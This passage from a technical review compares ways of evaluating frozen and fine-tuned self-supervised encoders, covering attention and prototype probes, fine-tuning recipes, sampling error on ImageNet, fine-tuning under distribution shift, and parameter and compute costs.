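The attention head's lead over the linear probe grows from 7.9 to 11.3 points as labels become scarcer. We would expect the lead to shrink if it came mainly from what the larger head learned from the labels. The training schedule weakens this argument, though. With batches of 4,096 images, 90 epochs take about 28,000 updates on the full set but only about 1,400 on 5% of it. If Psomas and colleagues kept this schedule, the linear probe may have stopped further from its optimum with 5% of the data.

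### Sound recordings

Sound is a harder test for pooling than ImageNet photographs, because a bird call may fill only a few patches of a spectrogram and several species may call at once. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* introduced Bird-MAE, a masked autoencoder pretrained on 1.7 million bird vocalizations. The table gives the mean average precision, in percent, that the paper reports on HSN, a set of recordings from the High Sierra Nevada with 21 species. Audio-MAE was pretrained on many kinds of sound.

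| Encoder | Linear, average | Small non-linear network, average | Attention | Prototypes | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird-MAE ViT-L | 13.3 | 15.2 | 47.8 | 50.0 | 55.3 |
| Bird-MAE ViT-B | 13.1 | 17.2 | 43.1 | 43.8 | 52.1 |
| Audio-MAE ViT-B | 9.4 | 10.5 | 31.4 | 20.9 | 43.1 |

For the ViT-L, the non-linear network has 535,000 weights and the prototype head 430,000, so the number of trained weights can't explain why the prototype head scores more than three times as high.

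Prototypes beat attention on Bird-MAE but did much worse on Audio-MAE. Prototypes compare the tokens as they are, so they probably work well only if single tokens already resemble the calls of particular species. An attention head can rearrange the features with its value projection.

The Bird-MAE team chose its settings using HSN, so the HSN scores may be too high. On seven other bird data sets, the gap between prototypes and fine-tuning was, if anything, smaller. Across all eight, it averaged about three points for the ViT-L.

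*Unmute the Patch Tokens*, also from ICLR 2026, compares heads on 13 data sets. Rauch and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination of encoder, data set and head, and averaged the results over five seeds. The table gives mean average precision for Audio-MAE on the five general sound data sets.

| Data set | Linear, class token | Convolution | Attention | Prototypes |
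|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSet, small balanced subset | 8.4 | 11.9 | 17.1 | 22.3 |
| FSD50K, mixed sounds | 19.7 | 40.6 | 45.2 | 49.7 |
| DESED, household sounds | 57.5 | 84.1 | 83.6 | 85.6 |
| SPASS, city soundscapes | 58.9 | 80.0 | 79.2 | 80.0 |
| URBAN, city soundscapes | 58.7 | 85.3 | 82.5 | 85.2 |

Across the six encoders and these five collections, the attention head beat the convolutional head in 20 of 30 comparisons. It won all 12 on AudioSet and FSD50K, often by a wide margin. The convolutional head's 10 wins were all on the three soundscape sets, which have between 10 and 28 classes, and most were by less than two points. Attention therefore looks like the safer choice when there are many classes, while neither head has a clear advantage when there are few.

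An attention head can also do worse than a linear probe. BEATs scored 24.7% on AudioSet with a linear probe on its class token and 21.9% with the attention head. Three of the encoders, including BEATs, also have versions that their developers fine-tuned on AudioSet labels, and for all three the linear probe scored higher on AudioSet than the attention head. For EAT, fine-tuning raised the linear score from 17.3% to 44.3% and the attention score from 26.1% to 41.9%. Supervised training had moved the class information into the class token, much as DINO's loss does for images.

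Prototypes did best overall, but their lead depended on recordings containing several sounds at once. On short recordings of single spoken words, the attention head raised Audio-MAE from 12.4% to 84.9%, compared with 79.5% for prototypes.

### Does a stronger head measure the head?

The objection to large convolutional heads also applies to attention heads, because any probe's score depends on both the encoder and the trained head, as *Loss-Invariant Projections as Passive Probes of Learned Representations* (2026) points out.

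Giving every encoder the same head makes a comparison fairer because no encoder benefits from a larger one. *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) uses the same attention head for every encoder, with 15.9 million weights, about 5% of the size of the encoders. The head's design can still suit one encoder better than another.

*Can Visual World Models See Force?* (2026) compares a linear probe with an attention head of 4.3 million weights for estimating forces from video. With the attention head, the correlation between predicted and true force rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for V-JEPA but fell for VideoMAEv2, a masked autoencoder for video. The researchers had chosen the head from 36 configurations by its results on V-JEPA, so the comparison favours that encoder.

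Two experiments suggest that much of the gain on images comes from the encoder. In the first, Psomas and colleagues trained an attention head on a frozen MAE ViT-B, using photographs of 101 kinds of food. They then ran a k-NN test on ImageNet with the pooled vectors, and accuracy rose from 46.1% without the head to 58.2% with it. Food labels can teach the head very little about dog breeds or vehicles, so it must have learned a generally better way to pool the tokens.

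The other experiment used no labels for the pooling. CAPI's pretraining includes a predictor, a second network that gathers information from the patch tokens through attention. Darcet and colleagues averaged the output of the predictor's first attention layer and trained a linear probe on the result. The probe scored 81.1% on ImageNet, compared with 77.1% for a probe on the plain patch average.

An attention head trained on ImageNet labels made BEiTv2, a successor of BEiT, worse at finding photographs of the same car model. The share of searches whose top result was correct fell from 48.3% to 44.2%. The head had kept the information needed to recognize ImageNet classes but lost some details that distinguish cars.

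Reporting several heads helps show where a gain comes from. Lowe and colleagues compare two linear probes with a minimal attention head (one query vector and a linear classifier) and a larger attention head with non-linear layers. If the minimal head already gives most of the gain, better pooling probably explains it. If most of the gain appears only with the larger head, non-linear processing matters more.

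### Heads that peak after six epochs

The training schedule can distort an attention head's score as much as the head's design can. Psomas and colleagues' download page, *Efficient Probing heads*, provides trained heads for 37 encoders and lists the epoch at which each was saved. The schedule lasts 90 epochs, but seven heads reached their best validation accuracy at epoch 6. These include the heads for the five largest encoders, one of which, a DINOv3 model with about 7 billion weights, scored 88.4%.

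An attention head needs much longer to train on MAE features than on DINOv2 features. On an MAE ViT-B, the head reached only 60.0% after 10 epochs, below both the linear probe's 67.7% and its own final 75.6%. A DINOv2 ViT-B reached 83.6% after 10 epochs and 84.0% after 90, according to *Attention, Please!*. A short schedule would therefore make MAE look much weaker next to DINOv2.

The early peak probably has two causes. The tokens of the largest encoders may already separate the classes so well that the head has little left to learn. The recipe, which is the same for every encoder, may also use too high a learning rate for these models. It raises the rate gradually over the first 10 epochs, and the peak at epoch 6 comes before the rate reaches its full value.

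MAE's slow progress also depends on the training recipe. Darcet and colleagues got 79.4% for the MAE ViT-L after training their attention probe for only 10 epochs, with a different optimizer and a learning rate chosen for each model. Efficient probing got 79.3% for the same encoder after 90 epochs.

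## Full and partial fine-tuning

Linear, convolutional and attention probes all keep the encoder's weights frozen. Fine-tuning trains those weights on the labels too, so the patch tokens can change. A frozen MAE ViT-L reaches about 79% on ImageNet with an attention probe, while He et al. reached 85.9% by fine-tuning the same architecture.

### The recipe

A full fine-tuning run on ImageNet takes five steps.

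1. Load the pretrained encoder and attach a new linear layer with 1,000 outputs, which receives either the class token or the average of the patch tokens.
2. Give each block its own learning rate, lower for blocks nearer the input.
3. Distort the training images heavily, run them through the whole network and compute the cross-entropy loss.
4. Update all the weights, and repeat for 50 to 100 epochs while the learning rate falls towards zero.
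5. Measure top-1 accuracy on undistorted validation images.

In step 2, block l of an encoder with L blocks usually gets the learning rate

η · d^(L + 1 − l)

where η is the rate for the new linear layer and d is a factor below 1. Early blocks detect simple things such as edges and textures, which most tasks need, so the labels should change them less than the later blocks. He and colleagues use d = 0.75. In a ViT-L, the last block then trains at 75% of the full rate, block 12 at 2.4% and the first block at 0.1%. With these settings the early blocks barely move, so full fine-tuning is closer to training only the later blocks than its name suggests.

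The table compares the 2021 recipe with one that Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues used in 2026 and with the recipe for training from random weights.

| Setting | He and colleagues, after MAE | Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, after MAE | He and colleagues, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epochs for ViT-L | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Highest learning rate | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.0016 |
| Factor d per block | 0.75 | 0.75 | none |
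| Weight decay | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Drop path, ViT-L | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Drop path, ViT-H | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

All three recipes also use mixup, cutmix, RandAugment (random distortions such as rotation or contrast changes) and label smoothing, which spreads a tenth of the target probability evenly over all the classes. The 2026 recipe adds random erasing, which blanks out a rectangle in a quarter of the images. Apart from random erasing and stronger drop path, little has changed in five years, and the results are close. After about 1,600 epochs of MAE pretraining, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues got 85.71% for ViT-L and 86.79% for ViT-H, compared with 85.9% and 86.9% in 2021. They report the best validation score from any point in the run, which slightly inflates the results because the same images are used to pick the epoch and test the model.

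### What the score measures

A fine-tuned score measures how good the pretrained weights are as a starting point, but it also depends on the labelled data, the architecture and the training recipe. Comparing it with the score of the same network trained from random weights partly separates the effect of pretraining from these other factors. That baseline also depends on its training recipe, and a weak recipe makes pretraining look better than it is.

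He and colleagues found it hard to train large ViTs from scratch on ImageNet. Existing recipes often made the loss overflow, so they wrote their own, with a long warm-up, strong weight decay and a running average of the weights. The running average alone added 1.1 points for ViT-L and 2.2 points for ViT-H. MAE pretraining improves ViT-H by 3.8 points over this baseline, but the improvement would appear to be 6.0 points if the baseline lacked the running average.

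In the MAE paper, a ViT-L trained from scratch for 200 epochs reached 82.5%, while the same network reached 84.9% after 800 epochs of MAE pretraining and only 50 epochs of training with labels. Short pretraining helps much less. Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-L after about 160 epochs of MAE and got 82.24%, no better than the 200-epoch baseline.

*An Experimental Study on Exploring Strong Lightweight Vision Transformers* (Gao, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the recipe matters for a ViT-Tiny. Trained from scratch, the network scored 74.5% with a standard recipe and 75.8% with weaker augmentation and regularization, which suit a small model better. MAE pretraining brought it to 78.0%, so the apparent benefit is 3.5 or 2.2 points depending on the baseline. The classifier's input mattered even more for MoCo v3, which scored 73.7% with the class token and 76.8% with the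 average of the patch tokens. With the class token, pretraining would seem to have made the network worse than training from scratch.

The fine-tuned score can also depend little on how the encoder was pretrained. When Gao and colleagues pretrained MAE on 1% of the ImageNet photographs instead of all of them, the score after fine-tuning on the full labelled set fell only from 78.0% to 77.9%. A likely reason is that the encoder can learn most of what the task requires during 300 epochs of fine-tuning on 1.28 million labelled images.

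The choice of pretraining method matters far more when there are fewer labels. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for the same ViT-Tiny, fine-tuned on data sets of different sizes.

| Labelled data set | Training images | From scratch | MAE | MoCo v3 | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets (cat and dog breeds) | 4,000 | 26.1 | 76.5 | 87.8 | 89.3 |
| Aircraft | 7,000 | 9.4 | 64.6 | 73.7 | 73.6 |
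| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 42.7 | 78.9 | 83.9 | 84.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 438,000 | 57.1 | 64.0 | 63.7 | 64.7 |
| ImageNet | 1,281,167 | 75.8 | 78.0 | 76.8 | 77.2 |

When fine-tuned, MAE trails MoCo v3 by 11.3 points on 4,000 images but leads by 1.2 points on ImageNet. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the weak upper blocks of the small MAE encoder, which can be retrained with a large labelled set but not with a few thousand images. An ImageNet fine-tuning score is therefore a poor guide to how an encoder will do on a small task, even if it is fine-tuned on that task.

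The iNaturalist comparison is less stable than it appears in the table. MAE led MoCo v3 by 6.1 points in the 2023 version of the study. In the extended version, MoCo v3's score rose by 9.2 points and MAE's by 3.4, probably because the fine-tuning settings changed.

### Which differences are large enough to trust

Fine-tuned scores on ImageNet differ little. In the decoder-depth experiment on ViT-L, the linear score varied by 8 points but the fine-tuned score by only 0.5, and other changes to MAE pretraining show the same pattern. The table gives the lowest and highest top-1 accuracy across the variants in each experiment.

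| What the researchers varied | Encoder | Linear probe | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder depth | ViT-L | 65.5–73.5 | 84.4–84.9 |
| Cropping and colour changes in pretraining | ViT-L | 65.7–73.5 | 84.0–84.9 |
| Reconstruction target | ViT-L | 71.6–73.9 | 84.6–85.4 |
| Way of adding blocks during pretraining | ViT-H | 72.40–78.03 | 86.79–86.84 |

The ViT-H row comes from Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, who compared an ordinary MAE with three MAEs that began pretraining with four blocks and grew to 32 by copying existing blocks. The models' linear scores differ by 5.6 points, while their fine-tuned scores differ by 0.05 points, or 25 photographs out of 50,000.

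The range is narrow because a model trained without pretraining can reach most of the fine-tuned accuracy, and because fine-tuning can correct the last blocks, where many MAE variants seem to differ most.

To know which of these differences are real, we need the error that comes from testing on a finite set of images. If a model classifies a share p of all possible photographs correctly, its score on n random ones has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.85 and n = 50,000 this is

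√(0.85 × 0.15 / 50,000) ≈ 0.0016

or 0.16 points. A score of 85% therefore has a 95% interval of about 84.7% to 85.3%.

Two models tested on the same photographs tend to fail on the same ones, which makes the comparison between them more precise than if their errors were independent. With independent errors, the standard error of the difference would be √2 × 0.16, or 0.23 points, and a gap would need to exceed about 0.45 points. Suppose instead that model A alone is right on b photographs and model B alone on c. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n, and when the models are about equally accurate its standard error is close to √(b + c)/n. If b + c is 4,000, the standard error is 63/50,000, or 0.13 points, and a gap of 0.25 points is enough. When b and c are unknown, half a point is a safe threshold.

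By this standard, the 2.4-point gain that MAE gives ViT-L far exceeds sampling error. The difference between one decoder block (84.8%) and eight (84.9%) is within sampling error, and the drop to 84.4% with twelve blocks barely exceeds it.

*Contrastive Masked Autoencoders are Stronger Vision Learners* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2022) lists fine-tuned scores for a dozen methods on ViT-B. They range from 82.8% for DINO to 84.7% for the paper's own method, CMAE, which adds a joint-embedding loss to MAE. Six of the masked methods score between 83.6% and 84.0%, too close to rank with confidence. In an early experiment, simply adding the joint-embedding loss raised MAE from 82.9% to 83.1%, a gain that is also within sampling error.

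The 1.1-point gap between CMAE and MAE is too large to be sampling error, but the fine-tuning recipes differ. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their longest-pretrained CMAE model with a base learning rate of 0.00025, a quarter of the rate He and colleagues used for MAE, reasoning that better starting weights need smaller changes. A fairer comparison would tune the learning rate separately for each encoder.

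Sampling error is also only part of the uncertainty. Repeating the pretraining or the fine-tuning with another random seed gives a slightly different network, and Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues fine-tuned each model only once. Researchers who choose recipes by validation score also bias the comparison toward whichever method they spent the most time tuning.

### Training only the last blocks

Partial fine-tuning trains some of the encoder's blocks, whereas a linear probe trains none and full fine-tuning trains all of them. He et al. tested it on a ViT-L pretrained for 800 epochs, with the following results.

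| Trained part of the encoder | Top-1 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (linear probe) | 73.5 |
| The two-layer network in the last block | 79.1 |
| The last block | 81.0 |
| All 24 blocks | 84.9 |

Training one of the 24 blocks closes two thirds of the accuracy gap between linear probing and full fine-tuning, and training four or six brings accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning.

The linear probe runs for 90 epochs with almost no regularization, while the other tests use the full fine-tuning recipe. Those tests use the best of three schedules (50, 100 or 200 epochs) for each number of blocks, because training fewer blocks took more epochs. Some of the increase in accuracy from 73.5% to 79.1% may therefore come from the change in recipe.

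He and colleagues also ran the test on MoCo v3. It scored higher than MAE on the linear probe, 77.6% to 73.5%, but MAE scored higher with one trained block and led by 2.6 points with four. Which encoder scores higher thus depends on whether any of their weights are trained. Training one block raised MAE's score by 7.5 points, to 81.0%. MoCo v3 stayed below 81.0% with one trained block, so it gained less than 3.4 points.

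### Non-linear features or a large head

He et al. conclude that MAE's features are less linearly separable than MoCo v3's but are "stronger *non-linear* features". On this view, the frozen encoder contains the class information, but the linear probe is too weak to extract it.

Another possible explanation is that the score reflects what the trained block learned from the labels more than what the encoder learned in self-supervised pretraining, as can happen with a large convolutional head. A block of a ViT-L has about 12.6 million weights, twelve times as many as the linear classifier, and it learns from 1.28 million labelled images.

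The size of the trained block alone can't explain why MAE gained more than twice as much as MoCo v3, because both encoders got an equally large one. But the result doesn't prove that MAE's features were already organized by class. Joint-embedding methods train an encoder to ignore differences between crops and colours, which can remove details. MAE has to keep enough detail to reconstruct pixels, and a trained block might turn that detail into classes that the frozen features didn't separate in any simple way. Training the last block on top of 23 frozen blocks with random weights would be a useful control, but He and colleagues don't report it.

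Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues tested the non-linear claim more directly. They froze the encoder, joined the class token and the average of the patch tokens into one vector, and trained either a linear classifier or a small non-linear network on that vector. The network's hidden layers were as wide as its input. The results below, in percent, are for ordinary MAE encoders pretrained for about 1,600 epochs.

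| Encoder | Linear | One hidden layer | Two hidden layers | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-L | 75.18 | 75.41 | 74.81 | 85.71 |
| ViT-H | 75.12 | 74.38 | 73.82 | 86.79 |

The non-linear heads added 0.2 points at best and often lost accuracy. On a ViT-L pretrained for only 160 epochs they added more, but only 1.4 and 1.7 points. If the pooled vector held much class information in non-linear form, these heads should have used some of it. The heads may have been badly trained, since a larger head with good weights should at least match the linear one. Even so, these results are hard to reconcile with the 5.6 points that He and colleagues gained by retraining the two-layer network in the last block.

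The retrained network and a new head probably differ in where they apply the non-linear step. He and colleagues write that their classifier receives the class token, but Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues describe the original MAE recipe as averaging the patch tokens. If the classifier uses the average, the retrained network processes each patch token before the averaging, which a hidden layer on the averaged vector can't do. Retraining also changes a part of the encoder that pretraining had fitted to reconstruction, whereas a new head receives that part's output unchanged.

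The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than "strong but non-linear". Much of the class information is in the patch tokens, and extracting it takes a non-linear step before pooling. The pooled vector seems to contain little that a linear layer misses. Attention probes support this reading, raising the frozen ViT-L's accuracy from 76.0% to about 79% with far fewer trained weights than a block has. The last six points or so require changes to the encoder itself.

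### When fine-tuning damages good features

A fine-tuned model usually beats a linear probe on test images that resemble the labelled training images, but it can do worse on images that don't. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) used ten pairs of image types, training models on one type and testing them on the other. In one pair, the models trained on satellite images of North America and were tested on satellite images of Africa and Europe. The encoders were mostly convolutional networks pretrained with joint-embedding methods, but the ImageNet experiments used a CLIP ViT-B. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

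| What they trained | Same kind of image | Different kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Linear probe, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The differences on ImageNet were especially large. Fine-tuned CLIP reached 81.7% accuracy on the ordinary validation images, compared with 79.7% for the linear probe. On ImageNet-R, which shows the same kinds of objects as drawings, sculptures and other renditions, fine-tuning reached 52.4% and the linear probe 70.6%.

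Kumar and colleagues explain this with a two-layer linear network. In a small example of such a network, each input has two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and the correct output is x₁ + x₂. The pretrained encoder computes a single feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with b₁ = b₂ = 1, so the feature already equals the correct output. The head multiplies this feature by a number v, which starts at 0. In all the training examples x₂ is 0, so they give no information about b₂.

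A linear probe trains only v, finds v = 1 and is correct for every input. Fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together but not b₂, whose gradient is zero. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − b₁² constant, here at −1, and training stops when vb₁ = 1, so b₁ ≈ 1.27 and v ≈ 0.79. The model is right on all the training data, but for the input (0, 1) it outputs 0.79 instead of 1, because the encoder changed to compensate for a bad head only in the direction that the training data covered.

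If v starts at 1, the value that the linear probe finds, the loss is already zero and the weights don't change. Kumar and colleagues therefore recommend training a linear probe first and then fine-tuning from there. Their general theorem gives a lower bound on the error of fine-tuning for inputs outside the range of the training data. The bound holds throughout training and is higher when the initial head is further from the right one.

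The theory only partly describes real networks. Stopping the fine-tuning early didn't help much. Even when Kumar and colleagues chose the stopping point and learning rate by accuracy on the shifted images, fine-tuning reached 61.3% and linear probing 67.1%. Starting from the linear probe's head reduced the change in the features to about a twentieth of what it was in plain fine-tuning. But plain fine-tuning moved the features of the shifted images almost as much as those of the ordinary ones (average distances of 0.0167 and 0.0188), whereas in the theory the features of shifted images hardly change. Deep networks share their weights across all inputs, so the two-layer model probably overstates how far the damage is confined to the ordinary images.

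Linear probing beats fine-tuning only when the pretrained features are good and the distribution shift is large. Fine-tuning did better on CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, which closely replicate the original data, and could also do better with MoCo v1, whose features are weaker than MoCo v2's. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) reports that the effect of fine-tuning similarly depends on the distance between datasets. Its pretrained model scored 56.0% on ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Fine-tuning on ImageNet-R lowered this to 52.0%, while linear probing left it at 56.2%. Fine-tuning on ImageNetV2 raised it to 57.4%.

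An MAE encoder seems less likely to have this problem, because a linear probe does poorly on its features. He and colleagues tested their fine-tuned MAE models on several shifted versions of ImageNet. On ImageNet-R, ViT-H scored 64.4%, compared with 50.3% for the same network trained from scratch, but the smaller ViT-B scored 48.3%, below the 49.4% it reached when trained from scratch. They give no linear-probe scores on these sets, so we can't tell whether freezing the encoder would have done better.

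A later theoretical paper, *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026), disputes that a linear probe is always a safe starting point. It considers tasks that need features the encoder doesn't yet have. On these tasks, a linear probe gives the existing features the wrong weights even with unlimited data, because it compensates for the missing ones. In the paper's experiments, fine-tuning after the probe distorted the features about as much as plain fine-tuning did. This doesn't contradict the proof by Kumar and colleagues, which covers only the case of perfect pretrained features. The paper analyses a different remedy, a lower learning rate for the inner layer than for the outer one. The MAE recipe already uses a version of this, multiplying the learning rate by 0.75 with each block towards the input.

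In all these experiments the labelled images differ from the test images. When the two match but both differ from the pretraining images, the last blocks of a frozen encoder do worse than the middle ones. Fine-tuning on the new images can correct this. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) uses the fine-tuned accuracy of a ViT-B as a rough measure of the shift from the pretraining images, from 99.15% on flowers down to 89.58% on images with speckle noise. Odonnat and colleagues found that under a large shift the best vectors in the middle blocks came from inside the two-layer network, just after its non-linear step. If the encoder must stay frozen, choosing a different layer can therefore recover some accuracy.

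### When a frozen encoder does worse than training from scratch

With enough labels, a network trained from scratch often beats a probe on a pretrained one. On ImageNet, the MAE ViT-B scores 75.6% with an attention probe, while the same architecture scores 82.3% when trained from scratch. With few labels, the result depends on the encoder. On the 4,000 Pets images, Gao and colleagues got 90.9% from a linear probe on a DINO ViT-Tiny and 25.0% from one on the MAE version, compared with 26.1% from scratch.

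In *Channel-Aware Probing for Multi-Channel Imaging*, Marikkar, Husain and colleagues (2026) found that probing fell particularly far short of full fine-tuning on images with more than the usual three colour channels. Two of their three benchmarks contain microscope images of cells, in which separate channels record different stains or kinds of light, and the third (So2Sat) contains satellite images with 18 radar and spectral channels. They froze encoders that had learned from single channels without labels, then trained six kinds of pooling head on them, including attention and prototype heads. The table compares the prototype head, the best of the six, with published scores for training the whole network.

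| What was trained | Cells (CHAMMI) | Cells (JUMP-CP) | Satellite (So2Sat) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head only, standard probe | 56.41 | 39.34 | 64.24 | 53.33 |
| Head only, channel-aware probe | 69.75 | 64.82 | 66.90 | 67.16 |
| Whole network from scratch | 69.77 | 69.19 | 63.36 | 67.44 |
| Whole network from pretrained weights | 72.61 | 83.43 | 67.10 | 74.38 |

On average, the standard probe was 14 points worse than training from scratch, although it was slightly better on the satellite images. Fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights beat training from scratch by 7 points, so the weights were a useful starting point despite the probe's low average score.

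Marikkar and colleagues trace the problem to how the standard probe treats channels. In an ordinary photograph, the red, green and blue channels show nearly the same thing, and an encoder gives them nearly identical vectors, but in the cell images the cosine similarity between the vectors of different channels was only about 0.5. The standard method feeds the patches of all channels into the encoder as one long sequence, so attention mixes them, and the head then pools everything at once, which can let strong channels obscure weak ones.

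Channel-aware probing changes both steps without changing the encoder's weights:

- The encoder processes each channel separately, which keeps the channels' features distinct.
- The head pools the tokens within each channel, then applies the same pooling function to the resulting vectors, one per channel. This adds no trained weights.

Each change alone improved the average by about 9 points, and both together by 14. Part of the gain may come from matching pretraining more closely, since these encoders had only processed one channel at a time. The method also raised the average on the two cell benchmarks from 46.4% to 66.6% for OpenPhenom, another microscopy encoder.

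The channel-aware probe still trails fine-tuning by 7 points on average and by 19 on JUMP-CP, where the task is to identify which of 160 drugs a cell received. The scores for whole-network training come from other papers with their own training recipes, so small gaps, such as the 0.3 points between the channel-aware probe and training from scratch, aren't meaningful.

*How Does Distribution Shift Shape Pretraining Gains in Neural PDE Surrogates?* (2026) found that light adjustments can fail in the same way. It tests physical simulation networks, which approximate the solutions of differential equations, on shapes they haven't seen before. Training only the normalization layers and the head, 0.05% of the weights, was worse than training from scratch in three of four settings and equal in the fourth. Adding small trained convolutional modules to the frozen network, which increased its size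 by 5%, worked much better. In one setting, the modules gave an error of 0.0412, close to the 0.0387 of full fine-tuning.

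## What each test costs in parameters and compute

A test's resource requirements are the number of weights it trains and the computation needed to train them. A test that trains few weights can still need a lot of computation.

### Counting the trained weights

Take a ViT-B, whose tokens have 768 numbers each, and a task with 1,000 classes, such as ImageNet.

- **Linear probe.** Each class needs 768 weights and one constant, so the total is 768 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 769,000.
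- **Convolutional probe.** A 3 × 3 kernel with 256 output channels has 3 × 3 × 768 × 256 = 1,769,472 weights. Batch normalization with a trained scale and shift for each channel adds 512, and the classifier on the 256 averaged channels adds 257,000. The total is 2,026,984.
- **Depthwise-separable convolutional probe.** This version splits the convolution into two cheaper steps. A separate 3 × 3 filter for each channel combines neighbouring tokens (6,912 weights), and a 1 × 1 convolution then mixes the channels (196,608 weights). With the same normalization and classifier, the total is 461,032.
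- **Attention probe.** The 32 queries have 24,576 weights, the value projection has 768 × 768 = 589,824 and the classifier has 769,000, which makes 1,383,400.
- **Full fine-tuning.** A ViT block of width D has 12D² + 13D weights. Attention accounts for 4D², the two-layer network for 8D², and constants and normalization for 13D. The 12 blocks of a ViT-B therefore have 85.1 million weights. The layers before and after them add 0.7 million and the classifier 0.8 million.

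Partial fine-tuning of a ViT-L, whose width is 1,024, trains 12 × 1,024² + 13 × 1,024 = 12,596,224 parameters per fine-tuned block. The table also gives the counts for a task with 10 classes.

| Trained part | 1,000 classes | 10 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 769,000 | 7,690 |
| 3 × 3 convolutional probe | 2,026,984 | 1,772,554 |
| Depthwise-separable convolutional probe | 461,032 | 206,602 |
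| Attention probe, 32 queries | 1,383,400 | 622,090 |
| Full fine-tuning of ViT-B | 86,567,656 | 85,806,346 |
| One ViT-L block, without a classifier | 12,596,224 | 12,596,224 |

With 1,000 classes, the convolutional probe has 2.6 times as many weights as the linear probe. With 10 classes it has 230 times as many, because the linear probe shrinks in proportion to the number of classes while the convolution kernel stays the same size. The depthwise-separable head has fewer weights than the linear probe at 1,000 classes but 27 times as many at 10.

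Each extra class adds 769 weights to the linear probe but 257 to a convolutional head with 256 channels. The linear probe is therefore larger than the depthwise-separable head above 398 classes, and larger than the ordinary convolutional head above 3,457.

The prototype head's parameter count is proportional to the number of classes. *Can Masked Autoencoders Also Listen to Birds?* counts C × (20 × (D + 1) + 1) weights for C classes with 20 prototypes each, where D is the embedding dimension. On a ViT-L and a task with 21 bird species, this gives 430,000, compared with 21,000 for a linear probe and 2.1 million for an attention head. The paper calls the prototype head parameter-efficient on this basis. With 1,000 classes, though, the same formulas give 3.1 million for the attention head and 20.5 million for the prototype head, which is more than a ViT-L block has.

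An attention head's parameter count also depends on the width of the encoder's output, because the head's value projection grows with the square of that width. One version of BYOL, a joint-embedding method, uses a ResNet-50 encoder that outputs 2,048 numbers per position. *Attention, Please!* lists 6.3 million weights for an attention head on this encoder, about a quarter of the encoder's 26 million, and the head gained only 0.8 points over a linear probe. Readers therefore need a head's parameter count, the number of classes and the width of the encoder to judge whether the head is lightweight.

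### Compute for one image

One pass of an image through a ViT-B takes 17.58 billion floating-point operations (GFLOPs), according to *Attention, Please!*, counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation. Multiplying each of the 197 tokens by the 7.08 million weights in each of the 12 blocks takes 197 × 12 × 7.08 million, or 16.7 billion, operations. Comparing the tokens with one another in attention adds about 0.7 billion.

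A linear probe on the class token adds 768,000 operations, equal to 0.004% of the encoder's own. The 3 × 3 convolutional head adds about 347 million, or 2%. It has only 2.6 times as many weights as the linear probe but takes about 450 times as many operations, because it applies its kernel at all 196 positions.

The attention head takes about 11 million operations if it averages the tokens before the value projection. The depthwise-separable head takes 40 million, although it has a third as many weights. All of these heads take few operations compared with the encoder, so the number of encoder passes largely determines how much compute a probe needs.

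### Storing the features

A probe that uses a fixed crop of each training image can train on stored feature vectors. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) already suggests saving the features to disk when a model can process only 150 images per second. At that speed, one pass over the ImageNet training set takes 2.4 hours, and 90 passes take almost nine days.

To search for good settings, *Representation by Design in Generation* (2026) stores one vector for each ImageNet training image and uses the vectors to train probes at 33 learning rates for 60 epochs each. Without stored vectors, training these probes one after another would require running each encoder over the training set 1,980 times.

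It is also easier to train a probe for long enough when epochs take less compute. With stored features, the segmentation probes in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) each took less than an hour, compared with a few GPU-hours when the encoder ran throughout. On PASCAL VOC, the baseline encoder's score rose from 0.49 mIoU after 25 epochs to 0.55 after 50 and 0.60 after 100, so stopping at 25 epochs to save compute would have seriously underestimated this encoder.

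Storage limits the method when the head uses patch tokens. Storing one ViT-B vector per ImageNet training image takes 3.9 gigabytes at four bytes per number, but storing all 196 patch tokens takes 771 gigabytes. Lowe and colleagues had to hold every training patch in memory when they used k-NN to label image regions. They needed up to 160 gigabytes for a ViT-B and 240 for a ViT-L, and left out a data set of 118,000 images because it didn't fit.

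Storing features also prevents the use of new random crops in each epoch, which can lower accuracy. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) trained linear probes on small encoders pretrained with labels. Storing the features lowered accuracy from 73.9% to 72.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 95.0% to 94.4% on CIFAR-10. In the ImageNet-100 experiment described earlier, however, a fixed crop raised the scores of MAE encoders by one or two points. The CIFAR datasets each have only 50,000 training images, so their probes may have needed random crops to avoid overfitting, while the ImageNet-100 probes were probably still underfitting.

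*CanViT* (2026) stores the class tokens of randomly augmented images in a separate file for each epoch, then searches over the loss, optimizer, learning rate and other settings without running the encoder again. For a ViT-B on ImageNet, 90 such files would take about 354 gigabytes.

### Training many heads at once

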